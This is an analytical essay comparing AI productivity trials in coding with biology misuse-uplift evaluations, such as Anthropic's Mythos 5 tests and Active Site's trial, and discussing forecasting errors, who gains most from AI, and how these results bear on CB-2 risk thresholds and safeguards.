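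Companies can also make a model help useful work more than it helps misuse. Active Site's participants used models without safety classifiers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5, it added classifiers that restrict advanced biology research and pass blocked requests to an older model. It also began a programme to give vetted biologists fuller access. If these measures work, biologists in the programme could gain a great deal while attackers gain little. Biologists outside the programme would also lose some help.

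Anthropic has also treated performance on useful work as evidence about misuse. It gave six biologists with doctorates 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each worked with Mythos 5 and an expert in using language models. Anthropic considered the result the strongest sign from any single evaluation that Mythos 5 might have CB-2 capabilities. A practical advantage of testing with a useful task is that the model is unlikely to refuse it.

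Graders estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, with estimates ranging from 40 to 95. Finishing in two days instead of 72.5 gives a time ratio of about 0.03, a far larger saving than any coding trial has measured. But no team worked without AI, so the graders were guessing, and the experts who predicted METR's result were badly wrong. Nobody tested the designs in a laboratory either.

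### Two results below the forecasts

METR's first coding trial ran from February to June 2025, and Active Site's trial ran from June to August. Experts overestimated how much AI would help in both trials.

One possible shared cause is that benchmarks overstate how much AI helps in real settings. A benchmark question usually contains the information needed to answer it, but METR's developers and Active Site's novices had to supply much of that information themselves. Hong and colleagues cite METR's trial in discussing why models do better on benchmarks than novices do with the models' help.

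Anthropic similarly argues that AI performance in real use tends to lag behind performance on well-specified tests. It has seen this most clearly in software engineering but believes it is also true of biological research, so it gave less weight to Mythos 5's impressive test scores. Anthropic is well placed to notice such a gap, but the argument also supported its decision that the model fell short of CB-2.

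The two forecasting errors differed somewhat. METR's forecasters expected AI to save a lot of time, but the trial's interval excludes any saving. Active Site's forecasters expected AI to multiply the success rate for the core sequence by 2.25, which is within that trial's interval. They may therefore have been right about AI's relative effect, though they were clearly wrong about how many people with AI would finish. They also overestimated the success of people without AI, so part of their error was underestimating the difficulty of laboratory work.

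Forecasters may expect too much of experiments in general. Hong and colleagues point to research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science. If forecasts were too high for 80% of trials on any subject, two trials in a row would fall short of their forecasts 64% of the time, and no explanation specific to AI would be needed.

The best evidence for a shared cause comes from the study by Zhang and colleagues, in which models of the same generation more than tripled novices' accuracy on biology questions. So the models did help when the problem was posed as a test. But the questions also differed from laboratory work in length, difficulty and the need for manual skill. A shared cause seems plausible, though these trials can't separate it from ordinary overoptimism. Researchers could test it by asking forecasters to predict AI's effect on two versions of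 the same task, one written like a benchmark and the other presented as it would arise at work.

### Who gains most?

If AI always helped the least skilled people most, a productivity trial could show which attackers to worry about. The evidence is mixed.

| Trial or exercise | Pattern | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| BCG, shoe task | Weaker consultants gained more | Most people could already do the task |
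| METR, first trial | AI slowed developers most on work they knew well | Evidence from small subsets |
| OpenAI | Experts gained more accuracy than students | Experts had a model that refused less |
| Hong and colleagues, cell culture | No clear difference by biology experience (P = 0.27) | Everyone was a novice |
| Anthropic, chemistry tests of Mythos 5 | People with more expertise got more from the model | Based partly on testers' impressions |
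| Anthropic, crop exercise | Generalists did at least as well as specialists | No team worked without AI |

Task difficulty could explain much of this. Suppose AI triples everyone's odds of success. On an easy task, it might raise a beginner's chance from 30% to 56% and an expert's from 90% to 96%, so the beginner gains more. On a hard task, the beginner might go from 1% to 3% and the expert from 30% to 56%. In both cases, the people who gain most are those who could almost do the task without AI. This fits the results for the weaker consultants at BCG, the experts in OpenAI's trial and the novices who made little progress with Active Site's core sequence.

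It doesn't explain why AI made METR's developers slower. Their familiarity with the code may be part of the reason, but METR's second trial doesn't clearly support that idea. The new developers included people working on smaller and less mature projects, where we might expect AI to help more. But their estimated time saving was smaller than the returning developers', although the intervals overlap and both groups withheld tasks.

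The ability to spot errors may also matter. Experts take time to check and correct the model's answers, which makes AI look less useful in a trial that measures speed but more useful in one that measures accuracy. A novice may accept a wrong answer without checking it and then fail. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. But experts can miss errors too, as BCG's consultants did when they accepted GPT-4's wrong analysis of a business problem.

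Difficulty in spotting errors may also explain why several of Anthropic's specialists thought that Mythos Preview "helps most where the user knows least". One of them cautioned that users who can't recognize mistakes outside their own field may overestimate how much the model helps.

The crop exercise offers some evidence that the benefit is real, because independent graders judged the plans. Two of the three generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Six teams are too few to be confident of that, and because no group worked without AI, it is unclear how large the specialists' advantage would otherwise have been on this task.

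Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists. This time the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The strongest generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Specialists still noticed technical problems that the model had missed. So the model may help a generalist write a plan close to a specialist's standard, but with errors that only a specialist would find before the laboratory work began.

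Refusals complicate OpenAI's result in particular. If refusals alone explained why the students gained less accuracy than the experts, they would have removed about 70% of the students' benefit. That seems like a lot, given that refusals affected only about a tenth of the students' conversations, unless they came at the most important steps. But neither group's gain was statistically significant, so there may be no real difference to explain.

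The people who gain most from AI in an office may not be those who gain most in a misuse trial, because the tasks differ in difficulty and people differ in how well they spot the AI's errors. A beginner can do many office tasks but cannot make a biological weapon. The weaker consultants' gains are therefore poor evidence that AI would help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

### Two trends that cannot yet be aligned

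AI seems to have become more helpful with both coding and biological protocols since early 2025. METR first measured a slowdown among its returning developers, then later estimated a time saving. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) said the new data suggested that newer models cause "material acceleration", but also called the trial method unreliable. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. They made the March 2025 estimate from memory about a year later.

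In Anthropic's protocol trials, average critical failures fell by more than half between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Mythos Preview. Developers in the METR trial that found a slowdown also used Sonnet 3.7. These results are not enough to conclude that both kinds of uplift rose together from a low level.

METR, however, compares work with AI to work without it, while the number of critical failures describes only the people who had AI. Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, critical failures fell by about a third, but the ratio of the AI arm's score to the control arm's rose by only 8%, so the misuse trend looks steeper when measured by critical failures.

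Both sets of evidence also have gaps where data would be most useful. The second coding trial lost many of the tasks and developers that probably benefited most from AI. Anthropic does not list its protocol trial among the evaluations for Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1. The company says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier, but it judged that Mythos 5 did.

Even two complete records could be misleading, because almost any two measures that improve with each new model will correlate. A better test would be whether models that are unusually good at coding for their date are also unusually good at helping with protocols. But small differences between models are hard to interpret. Mythos 5 was more capable overall than Mythos Preview, but scored 0.77 instead of 0.81 on one automated virology task. Anthropic attributes the lower score to shorter answers that left out steps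 that earned points, rather than to a loss of ability.

To line up the trends, researchers would have to run the same models through both kinds of trial at about the same time, with fixed tasks and a new control arm in each round. They would need to repeat this over several generations of models before a coding result could serve as an early warning about misuse.

### General productivity and "significant help"

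Anthropic conceded that, on a literal reading of CB-2, many models already gave attackers "significant help" by raising their general productivity, but said the danger it had in mind was a major change in what attackers could do, of the kind that continuous access to a world-leading expert might bring. CB-2 no longer contains the phrase "significant help", but Anthropic's CB-1 threshold still refers to models that can "significantly help" people, so it can be read literally in the same way.

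There are good reasons to distinguish general productivity gains from dangerous uplift. Search engines and spreadsheets also make attackers more productive, but they help people who develop vaccines and treatments too. And if a team lacks the expertise for an essential step, saving time on reading and writing does not bring it closer to a weapon.

Saving time can raise the chance of success by allowing more attempts. Suppose a team has two years, each attempt takes six months and each has an independent 10% chance of working. The team can make four attempts, which give it a 34% chance of at least one success. If AI halves the time per attempt, the team can make eight, and the chance rises to 57%, even though each attempt is no more likely to work. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase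 their chances of success".

Saving time is also hard to separate from replacing expertise. A score of 2 on Anthropic's red-teaming scale means that the model both saves an expert time and "fills gaps in adjacent domains". An expert whose gaps the model fills may no longer need to consult a colleague.

Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research, and it names weapons development as a field of concern. For now, the company evaluates only AI research under that threshold, and it looks for roughly a doubling in the pace of AI progress. A model could make a weapons team much faster without speeding up AI progress that much or replacing the scarce experts that CB-2 describes.

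The distinction is reasonable for defining CB-2, but productivity still matters when choosing safeguards. Anthropic takes it into account in practice. It concluded that Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 but still restricted access to their advanced biology capabilities. A productivity trial with trained biologists would help with such decisions, because it could measure how much faster a capable team works with AI even when the model replaces none of its members.
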